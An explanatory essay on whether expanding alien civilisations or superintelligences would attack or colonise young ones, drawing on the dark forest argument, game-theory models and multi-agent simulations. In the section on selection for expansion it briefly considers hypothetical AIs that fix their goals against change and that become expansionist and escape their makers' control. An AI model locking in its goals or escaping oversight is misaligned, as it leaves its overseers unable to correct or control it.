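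An agent's discount rate matters too, because the gains from colonising lie far in the future. Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect expanders to be patient. Mature civilisations have probably reduced the dangers that make the future uncertain. Impatient ones may never start projects that take millions of years, leaving the largest to patient ones. And an agent that can pause its own thinking would not have to experience the wait. Lane suggests that a very long-lived society might treat a danger a million years away much as humans treat one a century away. The society's discount rate would have to be below about 0.00007 per cent a year for it to give such a danger at least half the weight of a present one.

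A less patient agent might attack where a more patient one would hold back, because it gives less weight to distant retaliation. At a discount rate of 0.01 per cent a year, what the agent would lose to the young civilisation in 1,000 years keeps about 90 per cent of its weight, but retaliation that arrives after 10,000 years keeps only 37 per cent.

### Five agents

The paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a machine with an arbitrary goal, comes closest to the kind of agent Naudé's argument applies to. It values matter in proportion to the number of paperclips it can make, and it does not value a planet's inhabitants. They can influence its decision only by making the takeover riskier or increasing the resources required. Even so, it has no reason to begin with an inhabited planet if empty ones take fewer resources to exploit, unless the inhabitants are about to spread.

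A satisficer accepts any result that is good enough. If it wants the output of 10,000 systems and already has it, a young civilisation matters to it only as a threat to that output. A satisficer that is still short of its target, however, will accept any plan that would meet that target, including one that takes an inhabited system.

An agent that seeks knowledge may value a planet with a living culture far more intact than as raw material. Lane compares such an agent's patience to Jane Goodall's in her sixty-year study of chimpanzees, and he points out that the agent could make the culture less distinctive by revealing itself. But the agent may also want knowledge that takes computing power to find, such as mathematical proofs. In that case, it could leave the planet undisturbed and turn the surrounding stars into computers. The inhabitants would then be unable to expand, and they would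 be safe from conquest only as long as the agent did not fear them.

An agent that values all sentient life would have moral reasons to spare the inhabitants, but might still want the stars they would have settled. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler reports an argument by Carl Shulman about "Eudaimonians", who want as many people as possible to lead rich, happy lives. Shulman expects them to expand almost as readily as "Locusts", who only want to spread. Caring about everyone could even be a reason to intervene. Sandberg and colleagues describe a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering meeting one that plans to maintain a great deal of it. The first would gain by depriving the second of resources, even if it had to give up a lot to do so.

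The fifth agent wants to carry out as many computations as possible. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 joules of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. As the universe expands, the background radiation that fills space will cool from about 3 degrees above absolute zero today to about 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees in roughly 1.4 trillion years. The same energy could then allow about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many erasures. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest that such an agent would expand early to secure its matter and then lie dormant until the universe was colder. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers.

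The sleeper loses little by waiting. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a civilisation living on its own star's light takes almost nothing from the sleeper. A civilisation that spreads and uses up thousands of systems takes much more. They expect the sleeper to leave machines on guard, which might bar young civilisations from launching self-replicating probes for large-scale colonisation. The sleeper might also leave small civilisations alone if dealing with them took too many resources, or prevent them from arising at all. It wants nearly everything around the young civilisation but has little reason to take the home planet early.

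All this depends on waiting being worthwhile. The figure of 10<sup>30</sup> is based on the agent using energy to erase information and shedding the heat into the background radiation. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that an ordered physical system, such as a store of aligned particle spins, could absorb the disorder instead, though they think making one would take work unless it occurred naturally. If enough such systems already exist in nature, the agent has much less reason to wait. It would then want to use matter now and would treat a young civilisation much as a paperclip maximiser would.

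### Selection for expansion

Olson expects the few civilisations that expand to end up with nearly everything. For example, if one civilisation in a thousand spreads to 10,000 systems and the other 999 keep one each, the expander holds about 91 per cent of all occupied systems. A young civilisation should therefore expect any settlers who reach it to have unusually expansive goals, even if most civilisations have modest ones.

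Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, studies how this selection would work among colonists. In his model, "seeds" travel to "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and send out more seeds. The expected number of successful arrivals per colony, before allowing for oases that others have already taken, is

*G* = *R* / (*CA*),

where *R* is the resources available for seeds, *C* is the cost of each seed and *A* is the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. Suppose *G* were above 1 at the front of the expansion. Some colonists could then leave a little sooner, with fewer resources, and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until *G* falls to 1, when each colony at the front has on average a single successful successor and the front moves at the highest speed it can sustain.

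The result holds only if colonists have varied or changeable values, colonies are free to act on those values, and the fastest colonists have enough time to pull ahead. Hanson also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases, so whoever lands first keeps them.

This selection favours speed, so colonists who stop to subdue an inhabited planet will fall behind those who fly past it, unless the conquest is very quick. Hanson's model allows for lone inhabited systems amid large quiet regions full of unused resources, because the few colonists left behind would be in a hurry to catch up. Selection at the front is therefore a poor reason to expect expanders to seize young civilisations, even though it is a good reason to expect expanders to exist.

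Others expect selection to favour restraint. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who thought that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive its limits. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued similarly that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves once they had powerful enough weapons. Both processes could operate, but at different times. A civilisation has to survive its own weapons before it spreads widely. Selection among colonists would need only a few aggressive survivors to start, and it continues for as long as the frontier moves.

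Buhler distinguishes selection within a civilisation, where the groups keenest to expand gradually gain control of more resources, from selection between civilisations, where those with more expansive values end up with more territory. Buhler expects selection within civilisations to be much stronger, because it has more room to work. But it stops if a civilisation fixes its values before the keenest groups have pulled ahead, leaving only selection between civilisations. An AI that protects its goals and copies them faithfully into every probe could fix its values this way. It would then stay as greedy as it was at the start, however far it spread.

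Selection of either kind may also be weak. An agent that cares about art or happiness might colonise first to avoid falling behind, then pursue its real aims later. Buhler calls this the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". If most agents reason this way, expansion does little to select for particular values. A reader who commented on the essay added that if even mildly expansionist civilisations can travel at close to the speed of light, the most expansionist can hardly travel faster. If either point holds, expanders would have more varied final goals but would be no rarer.

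A carelessly designed AI could also become an expander by accident. Olson (2016), in *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, adds that this could happen even if most advanced aliens were "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain". They would have to prevent every such accident. Thorstad's doubts about convergence count for less here, because Olson's argument requires only one such machine, rather than most of them, to be expansionist and escape its makers' control.

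Naudé's warning against reading human instincts into machines applies most strongly to the assumption that an artificial mind would fear or hate its rivals. Competition among its copies could give it something like those instincts, but only if the copies' values could change. Even without them, a paperclip maximiser would want a planet's iron for making paperclips.

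## The dark forest argument and the two-player strike game

A civilisation might have reasons to attack a young one other than taking its iron. In Liu's novel *The Dark Forest*, the sociologist Luo Ji concludes that even a civilisation that only wants to survive should destroy any other it finds. He reasons from the axioms that survival is a civilisation's primary need and that civilisations keep growing while the total amount of matter in the universe stays the same.

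Liu adds two ideas to the axioms. The first, the chain of suspicion, starts with civilisation A being unable to tell whether civilisation B is peaceful. Even if B is peaceful, it cannot tell whether A is, and might attack out of fear. A knows this, which gives A another reason to attack, and B can work that out too. The second, the technological explosion, is the possibility that a civilisation's abilities could advance greatly in less time than a message or ship takes to travel between stars.

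### Why weakness is no protection

Without the technological explosion, an expander could ignore a planet that had nothing more dangerous than radio telescopes, or check on it every few thousand years. With it, the planet might be harmless when its signals leave and formidable by the time an attack arrives. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XVI* points out that a fleet's technology doesn't advance during the voyage, while the defenders have decades or centuries to improve theirs. This gives a fearful neighbour a motive to strike before the planet becomes a threat.

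Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction of Liu's argument with computer-checked proofs, puts the two dangers into one formula. If *p* is the chance that the other civilisation is hostile now, and *γ* is the chance that a civilisation not hostile now becomes a lethal threat before anyone can check, the total threat is

*π* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *γ*).

With *p* at 5 per cent and *γ* at 20 per cent, *π* is 24 per cent. A young civilisation cannot yet reach anyone, so nearly all of the threat it poses comes from *γ*. Ou concedes that the formula assumes that a civilisation that becomes able to destroy others would also be willing to. If only one in ten would be willing, the 20 per cent falls to 2 per cent.

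Ou proves that a civilisation can reach any level of power, however far behind it starts, if its random jumps in ability have no upper limit. If the jumps have a limit, a civilisation that is far enough behind cannot catch up before the next check, so the expander can safely wait.

The technological explosion is also a reason not to send settlers. Universe Today reasons that a fearful civilisation would consider sending warships futile and prefer to stay quiet. A weapon that hits its target at close to the speed of light gives the defenders the least time to prepare. Colony ships must slow down before arriving, so they need either more time or more fuel.

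### What the axioms leave out

*The Dark Forest Rule* (Yu, 2015) brought the idea into the scholarly literature by comparing it with Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which no authority keeps the peace and people have reason to attack one another out of fear. The paper also discusses how civilisations' levels of science and technology affect contact between them. It ends with a revised rule, to use concealment to avoid unknown risks, which is much milder than Luo Ji's advice to "open fire and eliminate them".

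Liu's two axioms do not imply that anyone should attack. Ou describes several cases in which both axioms hold and peace is still possible. The two sides might be able to verify each other's intentions, or someone might punish attackers. Defence might be so much easier than attack that strikes nearly always fail. Or the two sides might interact often enough that fear of later retaliation restrains them.

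The threat of retaliation can deter strikes even over long distances if both sides are patient. Suppose that in each round mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, mutual striking is worth 1, and striking a side that holds back is worth 5. If each side would answer a strike by striking in every later round, restraint is the better choice as long as both value the next round at least half as much as the present one, since (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. For civilisations 100 light-years apart, a round lasts at least 200 years, so their discount rate must be no higher than about 0.35 per cent a year. An expander patient enough to found interstellar colonies probably meets that condition. But its victim has to survive to retaliate, and a civilisation confined to one planet might not.

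The chain of suspicion does not have to end in war either. Let A's fear be the probability it assigns to a strike by B. It starts at *π*, and A then adds the chance that a peaceful B will strike out of fear. Ou describes the tempting shortcut of assuming that this chance equals A's own current fear. Under that assumption, a fear of 10 per cent grows to 19, 27 and 34 per cent, and eventually towards certainty.

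But a peaceful civilisation would strike only if its fear passed some threshold. In Ou's model, a failed strike exposes the attacker to a return strike, so the threshold is about 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that a strike succeeds. If *q* is 70 per cent, the threshold is 30 per cent and a fear of 10 per cent never grows. If *q* is 95 per cent, the threshold is 5 per cent and the same fear leads everyone to strike.

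Ou's formal model does not include the axiom that matter is finite. Ou suggests informally that competition for resources makes threats more likely, but derives the case for striking from fear alone.

### Naudé's two game trees

Naudé adapts two game trees from a 2020 article by Shehab Yasser. In both, a civilisation that is destroyed gets −1, one that strikes gets a positive amount, *b*, and every peaceful outcome is worth 0 to both sides. Naudé describes *b* as the value of preventing a possible future hostile action by Earth.

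One game tree models contact. Earth first decides whether to broadcast, without knowing that an advanced civilisation lives near Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun.

- If Earth stays silent, both sides get 0 whatever the aliens do.
- If Earth broadcasts and the aliens reply or stay silent, both get 0.
- If Earth broadcasts and the aliens strike, Earth gets −1 and the aliens get *b*.

Backward induction starts with the aliens' choice. If Earth broadcasts, the aliens get *b* by striking and 0 by not striking, so they strike. Earth can foresee this, so it stays silent and gets 0 instead of −1. Silence is never worse for Earth than broadcasting, and it is better if the aliens would strike.

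The other tree begins when the aliens have received a signal from Earth.

- If the aliens strike, they get *b* and Earth gets −1.
- If the aliens do nothing and Earth later strikes, the aliens get −1 and Earth gets *b*.
- If neither strikes, both get 0.

Earth moves last and prefers a payoff of *b* to 0, so it would strike. The aliens therefore expect −1 if they do nothing and *b* if they strike, so they strike at once. Since Earth has no interstellar weapons, its move has to come after a technological explosion.

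The aliens would strike even if Earth could never strike, because they would get 0 by leaving it alone and *b* by striking. This makes little sense if *b* is the value of averting an attack, because there would be no attack to avert. The tree counts the same danger twice, as a loss of 1 if the aliens wait and Earth strikes, and as a gain of *b* if the aliens strike first.

Suppose that a strike lowers the aliens' payoff by *k*, that being destroyed lowers it by 1, and that Earth would destroy them with probability *h* if they did not strike. Striking is then worth −*k* and leaving Earth alone is worth −*h*, so the aliens should strike only if *h* is greater than *k*. If *k* is 0.05, for example, they need to think there is more than a 5 per cent chance that Earth would destroy them.

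Naudé writes that the dark forest closely resembles the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But in his game trees, only the victim ends up worse off than it would under peace. The striker gets *b*, which is better than the 0 it would get from peace.

### Changing the payoffs

Naudé's result also depends on assuming that peace is worth nothing, that a strike always works and the striker loses nothing by it, and that the other side would gain by striking later. The table uses his way of counting, with *b* set at 0.2, and changes these assumptions one at a time. In it, the aliens are the expander and Earth is the young civilisation.

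| Assumption | What the young civilisation would do later | Value of striking | Value of leaving alone | Expander's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naudé's payoffs | Strike | 0.2 | −1 | Strike |
| Peace is worth 0.5 to both | Keep the peace | 0.2 | 0.5 | Leave alone |
| Peace is worth 0.5 to the expander only | Strike | 0.2 | −1 | Strike |
| Striking costs either side 0.3 | Keep the peace | −0.1 | 0 | Leave alone |
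| Striking costs only the expander 0.3 | Strike | −0.1 | −1 | Strike |
| Strikes work 80% of the time, and the survivor of a failed strike destroys the attacker | Keep the peace | −0.04 | 0 | Leave alone |
| The young civilisation can never strike | Nothing | 0.2 | 0 | Strike |

An expander that wants peace and someone to talk to will still strike if it expects the young civilisation to attack later. The outcome depends first on whether the young civilisation would rather have peace than strike, and the expander has to guess this about beings who may not exist yet. It also depends on whether the young civilisation would lose something by striking. If the losses from striking deter both sides, they have peace, but if only the expander would bear them, it will accept a payoff loss of up to 1.2 to avoid being struck.

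Imperfect weapons can make striking a bad choice, because a victim that survives can hit back. At 80 per cent reliability, a strike is worth 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.04 to either side, so neither attacks. The break-even reliability is about 83 per cent. A young civilisation lacks this protection because it cannot hit back. If the expander loses nothing when a strike fails, striking is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and it attacks.

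PBS Wisconsin's *Dark Forest*, an episode of a science programme, uses different payoffs. Being destroyed is infinitely bad, and striking carries a "guilt cost". If leaving the other side alone involves any chance of destruction, no finite amount of guilt can outweigh it, so a civilisation should always strike. However, if striking also carries some risk of destruction, for example from retaliation, both choices are infinitely bad and expected utility cannot rank them.

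Ou avoids this by making the loss from extinction very large but finite. The cost of striking then becomes negligible, but the fear needed to justify a strike still doesn't fall below 1 − *q*, because a larger loss makes both waiting and a failed strike look worse.

Earth's choice in the contact tree also changes if contact is worth something. Suppose the aliens strike with probability *h* and otherwise send a friendly reply, which is worth 0.1 to Earth. Broadcasting is then worth 0.1 × (1 − *h*) − *h*, which is positive when *h* is below about 9 per cent. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* develops a fuller model, in which other societies may want either to communicate or to exploit the sender. Its solution is to broadcast some of the time, with a frequency roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That frequency can be extremely small for any one star, but there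 are so many stars that the model still supports sending some messages.

### War as the safer bet

Naudé's aliens would strike even if they were certain that Earth meant no harm. In *A Game of Stars*, the philosophers Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) describe a situation in which both sides might prefer peace and still go to war. Their argument starts from the view in the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from how people use them in a context. Someone can learn an unknown language from scratch, but only by interacting with its speakers and seeing what they do when they say things. Signals exchanged between stars provide no such context, so the two sides could not communicate meaningfully.

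In their informal analysis, this may lead the two sides into a Hobbesian trap, where each attacks only because it fears the other will. According to *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam 2026), which compares sixteen treatments of the decision to strike, their analysis carries over a two-player game from the Cold War in which war is the "risk-dominant" equilibrium.

The underlying game is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. The stag is the better prize, but a hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate will hunt a hare instead. The table shows a version with invented payoffs, listing A's payoff first. If one side strikes while the other waits, the attacker loses 10 and the side that waited loses 100. If both strike, each has some chance of surviving and loses 60 on average.

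| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −100, −10 |
| A strikes | −10, −100 | −60, −60 |

If A expects B to wait, A does best to wait too, since 0 is better than −10. If A expects B to strike, A does best to strike, since −60 is better than −100. The same is true for B, so peace and war are both equilibria, though both sides are better off with peace.

In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to wait or strike. At those odds, waiting is worth −50 and striking −35, so war is risk-dominant. A should strike whenever it thinks the chance of B striking is above 20 per cent. If a strike gave so little protection that mutual war cost each side 95, the threshold would rise to about 67 per cent and peace would be risk-dominant.

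Ou argues for judging the options by even odds, using a result by the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. Suppose each side estimates how well strikes work, with a small error. A side whose estimate is on the borderline between waiting and striking thinks the other's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so it treats the other as equally likely to wait or strike. Ou proves that, in this kind of game, both sides then choose the risk-dominant action.

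In Ou's own version, striking is risk-dominant if *q* is greater than (1 − *π*)/2, provided that extinction is a much greater loss than making a strike. If a tenth of civilisations would strike regardless, the success rate must be above 45 per cent. Above 90 per cent, peace is no longer an equilibrium. So Naudé's conclusion follows from fear alone if some civilisations are hostile and strikes are almost certain to work, with little loss to the attacker.

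A good translation would not be enough to prevent the war. In the table, a side that plans to strike loses 10 if the other waits and 60 if the other strikes, so it too would like the other to believe it is peaceful. A promise to wait is therefore uninformative, even when both sides understand it perfectly. A signal could help if a hostile civilisation would lose too much by faking it. Ou mentions irreversible disarmament, gifts of resources and the disclosure of technology. Such a signal works if a peaceful sender gives up no more than being trusted is worth, and a hostile sender gives up at least that much.

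Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underrated threat to humanity's existence, and that even knowledge of where aliens live would be dangerous to spread. But the trap of mutual fear requires each side to know about the other, so it may never arise between an expander and a young civilisation. If the young civilisation has not detected the expander, the expander has no reason to worry about being attacked out of fear. It still has to worry about what the young civilisation may become, so the dark forest argument's technological explosion applies even without its chain of suspicion.

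### Games from Liu's trilogy

Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, analyse several situations from Liu's novels as separate games, including survival, deterrence, first contact and "big bang" games. Dam reports that one of their games includes anonymous others who act the same way whatever the players do. In some of their games, somebody outside the game immediately destroys any civilisation whose position becomes known.

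Under that assumption, even a weak civilisation can deter an attacker. In the novels, Luo Ji stops an invasion by threatening to reveal where the invaders, the Trisolarans, live. The credibility of such a threat depends on the invaders' plans. If they mean to kill everyone, the defenders lose nothing by carrying out the threat, even if the broadcast also reveals their own position. By backward induction, the invaders should then stay away. But if the invaders mean to occupy the planet and let the defenders live, the broadcast might get the defenders killed, so they would carry out the threat only if they would rather die than submit. The threat is therefore better protection against a strike than against colonisation, and it is useless against an attacker whose home the defenders cannot locate.

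Dam also notes that Navarro and Pereau apply the volunteer's dilemma to the strike. In the volunteer's dilemma, every player benefits if any one of them acts, but each would rather someone else did. In the symmetric equilibrium of the standard version, published by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann in 1985, each of *n* players holds back with probability (*c*/*v*)<sup>1/(*n* − 1)</sup>, where *c* is the cost of acting and *v* is the benefit to each player.

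Suppose an expander gains ten times as much from the removal of a young civilisation as it loses by carrying out the strike. With two expanders, each strikes with a probability of 90 per cent, and there is a 1 per cent chance that neither does. With ten, each strikes with a probability of only about 23 per cent, and the chance that nobody strikes rises to about 8 per cent. An expander among many others therefore has some reason to leave the strike to them. Colonising is different because only the expander that takes the planet gets it.

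### Can anyone hide?

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, objects that civilisations could not easily hide, because only a little dust blocks the view between stars. An advanced civilisation could study other stars by building large telescopes, using its sun's gravity as a lens or sending probes. If its rational policy were extermination, it could examine every star and destroy whatever lived there. Since humans are still alive, Smith infers that nobody is doing this. He also questions who would carry out the exterminations if every civilisation were too frightened to build anything visible.

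Andrews makes a similar point about Earth in *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*, a National Geographic article updated in October 2025. Earth's radio signals have been leaking into space for decades, and the astronomer Seth Shostak doubts that people would ever switch off their radars out of caution. He also thinks a civilisation might try to hide but fail because its methods are too crude to fool a more advanced observer.

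One reply is that hiding can be worthwhile without being perfect. In Ou's model, it pays if

(*λ*<sub>R</sub> − *λ*<sub>H</sub>)(*ρ*<sub>D</sub> − *ρ*<sub>0</sub>)*M* > *B* + *C*,

where *λ*<sub>R</sub> and *λ*<sub>H</sub> are the chances of detection when broadcasting and when hiding, *ρ*<sub>D</sub> and *ρ*<sub>0</sub> are the chances of extinction with and without detection, *M* is the loss from extinction, *B* is the benefit of open contact and *C* is the cost of hiding. Suppose hiding only reduces the chance of detection from 50 to 40 per cent, and detection raises the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points. Hiding is still better if extinction would be more than 200 times as bad as losing the benefits of contact and paying for concealment. If telescopes find everyone anyway, the two chances of detection are equal and hiding achieves nothing.

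If civilisations are easy to detect, they have less reason to stay silent, but this does little to weaken the case for striking, since hunters can find more targets. Humanity's survival is better evidence against hunters, though its strength depends on what they look for. If they respond to radio, and Earth has been audible for about a century, only those within about fifty light-years could have heard it and struck by now, even with weapons that travel at the speed of light. Hunters that look for planets with life have had far longer to find and strike Earth, so humanity's survival is stronger evidence against them.

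Andrews also reports the objection that civilisations would hardly need to compete, because the distances between them are so great that each would have almost limitless worlds and stars of its own. That may be true of modest civilisations, but not of an expander. Abundance also does not refute Ou's argument for striking, which does not depend on scarcity.

The astrophysicist Moiya McTier told Andrews she doubts that every alien society would respond to strangers with fear, or that all the groups within one society would agree. *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* also warns against treating a civilisation as a single rational actor, and adds that nobody can predict what would be rational for aliens without knowing how much risk they would accept. These are good reasons to doubt that universal fear explains why we have detected no alien signals. They are weaker objections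 to Naudé's scenario, in which one superintelligence makes the decisions. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford also described to Andrews a "nightmare scenario" that, like Brin's berserkers, needs only one hostile civilisation.

Jebari told Andrews that if many civilisations could destroy Earth, we need to explain why none has. Perhaps a galactic empire keeps the peace, or interstellar attack is very difficult. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that the presence of many unobserved civilisations may prevent the Hobbesian trap.

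### A reason to hide is a reason not to colonise

The dark forest argument is that a civilisation should stay hidden and strike any other it finds. Ou shows that the case for hiding is much stronger than the case for striking. Hiding is worthwhile when some civilisations are hostile, broadcasting makes detection more likely and extinction is bad enough. To be worthwhile, striking must also succeed most of the time. Yu's revised rule keeps only the advice to hide.

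An expander can hardly follow that rule. Settlements need energy and give off heat, and a fleet slowing down near its destination may be visible from far away. In Ou's inequality, the cost of hiding, *C*, would include all the stars the expander had to leave unsettled. Naudé attributes both the fear of discovery and the drive to colonise to the same superintelligence, but the stronger either motive is, the less the superintelligence should act on the other.

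A frightened agent would do better to strike covertly, for instance by launching a weapon from far from its home, or by diverting an asteroid so that the destruction looked natural. It would still have to allow for witnesses it has not detected, but it would need to avoid notice only during the attack, whereas a colony has to avoid notice for as long as it lasts. A colony with a 0.001 per cent risk of detection each year would have an almost 10 per cent chance of being found within 10,000 years.

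An expander that is already conspicuous risks less by adding a colony, because one more among thousands hardly makes it easier to find. But if it has spread openly for a million years and nobody has attacked it, it has some evidence that nobody dangerous is nearby or that it can defend itself. Either way, it has less reason to fear a civilisation that has only just learned to use radio.

Settling on the young civilisation's planet adds to the risk of exposure for an agent that is still hidden. If the civilisation revealed itself by broadcasting, every other hunter in range may already know the location where the agent would be settling.

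## What simulated civilisations do when a weaker one may overtake them

In the dark forest games, striking is a single choice between known payoffs. An actual expander would watch a young civilisation grow, get unreliable readings of its technology, and repeatedly decide whether to act. Kuusela and Roy built their simulation to study such decisions. One of their experiments puts a strong civilisation next to a weaker one that may overtake it, as a young civilisation might overtake an expander.

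### Planning against another planner

Each simulated civilisation solves a planning problem called an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP. The problem is "partially observable" because the civilisation cannot see the true state of the world, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states and updates them after every observation. It is also uncertain about the other civilisation's beliefs and likely plans, which makes the problem "interactive".

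*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) offers this approach as an alternative to looking for a Nash equilibrium. The agent chooses whatever does best against its own model of the other. Because beliefs about beliefs can be nested without end, a computer can in general approach the best plan but never calculate it exactly.

Kuusela and Roy limit each civilisation's reasoning about the other to two levels. A level 0 civilisation acts at random. A level 1 civilisation plans, but assumes that the other is at level 0. A level 2 civilisation assumes that the other is at level 1. So if a strong civilisation at level 1 expects to be overtaken, it fears that its neighbour will attack at random. At level 2, it considers whether the neighbour would gain anything by attacking.

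Having level 0 civilisations act at random has a large effect. If they always did nothing, a level 1 civilisation would have no reason to fear any other.

Computation grows quickly with the number of civilisations and levels of reasoning. The planning algorithm needs 3 sets of search trees for two civilisations at level 2, 91 for ten at level 2, and 820 for ten at level 3. All the experiments use two civilisations.

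### The simulated universe

The civilisations have random positions on a square with sides of length 1, and each knows where the other is. A civilisation's technology level, *τ*, follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1:

*τ* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*(*t* − *m*)</sup>),

where *t* is its age, *s* is its speed of growth and *m* is the age at which it is halfway up the curve. It can observe and attack anything within a distance of 0.1 × tan(*πτ*/2). That distance is 0.1 at a technology level of 0.5 and about 0.63 at 0.9. Above roughly 0.96 it covers the whole square.

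Suppose two civilisations begin at the same time. The early starter has *s* = 0.1 and *m* = 50, and the late starter has *s* = 0.3 and *m* = 60. At step 55 their levels are 0.62 and 0.18. The late starter catches up at step 65, when both are at 0.82 and can reach a distance of 0.34. The early starter has about ten steps in which it can strike if they are 0.15 apart, and between one and two if they are 0.3 apart. If they are more than 0.34 apart, it cannot strike before its neighbour overtakes it.

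At each step, one randomly chosen civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack succeeds if the target is within reach and has a lower technology level. Hiding makes a civilisation's technology look less advanced than it is, but does not conceal its position. Each further attempt to hide has less effect than the last.

A civilisation receives a reward of −1 whenever another destroys it. Hiding may carry a penalty, and attacking carries an "attack reward", which mainly represents moral reluctance, since weapons in the model take almost no resources. Everything else has a reward of 0. Kuusela and Roy call a civilisation "selfish" if its attack reward is 0 and "weakly universalist" if it is −0.1. The second label is a little misleading, since such a civilisation minds attacking another a tenth as much as being destroyed itself.

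A destroyed civilisation's age resets to zero and it starts to grow again, so a strike only delays the rival.

### Attacks without a motive

In one experiment, Kuusela and Roy varied the attack reward from −0.2 to 0.1 and ran the simulation for a hundred steps at a time. There were very few attacks when the reward was negative. When it was positive, attacks made up about half of all actions, because the stronger civilisation attacked on almost every one of its turns.

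At exactly 0, about a quarter of actions were attacks. The stronger side had half the turns and attacked on about half of those. Runs of consecutive attacks lasted 1.3 actions on average and peaceful spells lasted 3.9, about as expected if each action had an independent one-in-four chance of being an attack.

Fear explains little of the violence in Kuusela and Roy's simulations, although their abstract says that selfish civilisations always create "a war-like universe". They found that repeated attacks kept the weaker side so far behind that the stronger one could not plan far enough ahead to see any benefit in striking early. The stronger side attacked because it had no reason to prefer one action to another, so even a slight reluctance should be enough to stop a civilisation from attacking a neighbour that poses no danger.

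### The overtaking experiment

In the overtaking experiment, the strong side knows that it is ahead but assigns some probability to the weak side overtaking it within a set number of steps. The algorithm then works out each side's best first action. Kuusela and Roy repeated this for different probabilities of overtaking and different beliefs about what the other side expected.

| Attack reward | How each side models the other | Strong side attacks | Weak side hides |
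|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts at random | Always | Rarely |
| 0 | Rational, values known | Always | 17–66% of runs |
| −0.1 | Acts at random | More often as overtaking looks likelier | Rarely |
| −0.1 | Rational, values known | Never | 0–8% of runs |
| −0.1 | Rational, with a 50% chance of being selfish | 0–23% of runs | 31–50% of runs |

The selfish result follows almost directly from the payoffs. If a civilisation loses nothing by attacking a weaker one that might become dangerous, attacking is the better choice.

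With an attack reward of −0.1, the strong side should attack only if doing so lowers its expected future losses by more than 0.1. If it thinks the weak side acts at random, it has to worry about a random attack once the weak side is ahead. It doesn't have to worry about this if it thinks the weak side is rational and has the same attack reward, because the weak side, once ahead, would be safe from the strong side and would lose 0.1 by attacking.

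This reassurance depends partly on the shape of the growth curves. Two of these S-shaped curves can cross only once, so a civilisation that falls behind stays behind unless an attack sends the leader back to the start. If the lead could switch repeatedly, even a civilisation reluctant to attack might do so while it was ahead.

The strong side started attacking again when it thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the weak side was selfish. It never attacked when it put the probability of being overtaken below one half. When it put that probability above three quarters, it attacked in 14 to 23 per cent of runs, depending on what it thought the weak side expected.

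This is the main evidence for the abstract's claim that even "good, universalist civilisations" can attack pre-emptively, and it is statistically weak. The confidence intervals extend just under 25 percentage points either way, so even the highest figure is hard to distinguish from zero. The four results for a high probability of overtaking are somewhat more convincing together than any single figure. They average about 20 per cent, and if they are independent, the interval around that average is about 12 points either way, which excludes zero.

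The attack rate of 20 per cent is also surprisingly low. If overtaking is nearly certain and the weak side has an even chance of being selfish, the strong side faces almost a 50 per cent chance of having a selfish superior. That seems much worse than the 0.1 it would lose by attacking. Discounting may shrink the danger, and the victim's recovery makes an attack less useful. But an agent with fixed beliefs should choose the same best action every time unless two actions tie. The 20 per cent rate therefore probably reflects random sampling in the algorithm, or differences between the starting situations, and shouldn't be read as the probability that a rational civilisation would attack.

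The weak side's results are just as noisy. When both sides were selfish, the weak side hid most often when it saw a moderate probability that the strong side expected to be overtaken. Kuusela and Roy suggest that the strong side might be easiest to persuade in that range. They admit that this explanation is incomplete. A selfish level 1 civilisation attacks whenever overtaking is possible at all, so hiding would have to convince it that overtaking was impossible. When both sides were known to be weakly universalist, the weak side almost never hid, but uncertainty about the strong side's values made hiding common again.

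A young civilisation would hide in this way by appearing to develop slowly. This may help even when an expander already knows where the civilisation is, provided the expander is reluctant to attack without a good reason.

### Does more reasoning make war likelier?

The results in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* point to uncertainty about values, rather than reasoning about the other side's reasoning, as the cause of attacks from mutual fear. The title suggests that such reasoning makes these attacks more likely, but it had the opposite effect when values were known. Weakly universalist civilisations sometimes attacked when they modelled the other as random, but never when they modelled it as rational. Attacks returned only when values were uncertain, and that experiment had no level 1 version to show whether deeper reasoning contributed.

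Two levels are also too few for the full chain of suspicion. A strong civilisation at level 2 can imagine that the weak one fears a random attack, but not that it expects an attack motivated by fear, which would require a third level. The model represents preventive attack better than it represents the full chain.

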